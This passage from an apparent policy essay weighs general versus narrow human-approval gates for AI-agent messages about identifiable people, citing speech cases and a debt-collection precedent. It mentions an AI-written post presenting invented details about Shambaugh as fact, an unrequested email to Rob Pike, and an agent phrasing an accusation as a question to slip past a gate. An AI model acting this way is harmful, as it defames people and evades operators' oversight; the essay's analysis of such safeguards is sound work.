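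The courts haven't decided whether AI output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's death. Federal judge Anne Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties later agreed to settle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to show as expression. Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if a platform left those choices to an AI model.

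The free expression argument for protecting a message about someone depends largely on whether a person has adopted the text as their own. A user who asks for a complaint, reads it and sends it is speaking, just as if a secretary had typed it. A post that no human requested or read is harder to regard as anyone's speech, though its readers may still have a right to see it. A person's approval can therefore strengthen the case for protecting a message. None of this would excuse defamation, which the law can punish whether a person or an AI chose the words.

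### A general gate or a narrow one

A general gate would require approval for every message about an identifiable person. It is simple and hard to get around, and because it treats critics and admirers alike, it is harder to use against a particular viewpoint. But it would hold up nearly everything an office sends, and reviewers would become less careful.

A narrow approval requirement would cover only messages with certain features, most obviously a factual accusation, private data or contact with someone's employer. There is a US precedent for restricting contact with employers. Since 1977, federal law has barred debt collectors, with some exceptions, from discussing a person's debt with third parties, including employers, without that person's consent. The law helps protect people's jobs without restricting everything that debt collectors write.

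| Message | General gate | Narrow gate |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Draft accusing a contractor of fraud | No approval until sending | No approval until sending |
| (b) Thank-you email to a colleague | Approval | No approval |
| (c) Public comment calling a maintainer prejudiced | Approval | Depends on whether it implies facts |
| (d) Email to an employer about an invented degree | Approval | Approval, because of the accusation and the recipient |
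| (e) Post about a councillor's votes | Approval | Usually none, if it only reports the official record |

The narrow gate is most likely to fail on the public comment. A model might classify "prejudiced" as an opinion and let it through, even though a moral accusation can attract a crowd with few facts in it. The post about Shambaugh would have been easier to catch, because it named him in the title and presented invented details as fact. An agent could also phrase an accusation as a question, such as "Have you checked her degree?", so the gate has to cover what a reader would infer.

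Contact with an employer is easier to detect when the recipient's address belongs to the firm where the subject works than when it belongs to one where the subject has only applied for a job. The trigger will also stop some harmless messages, like a customer's email praising a driver to the driver's manager, but these should be rare and quick to approve.

A narrow approval requirement would not have stopped the email to Rob Pike, because it accused nobody and revealed nothing private. An operator would still need a separate limit on messages to strangers.

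If an American legislature imposed a narrow approval requirement, it would interfere with less speech than a general one, but courts would probably examine it more strictly because it depends on what a message says. A general requirement might look more neutral, but it would burden far more people. Companies and operators don't face this problem when they set their own rules, so they can adopt the narrow requirement now and adjust it when it stops the wrong messages.
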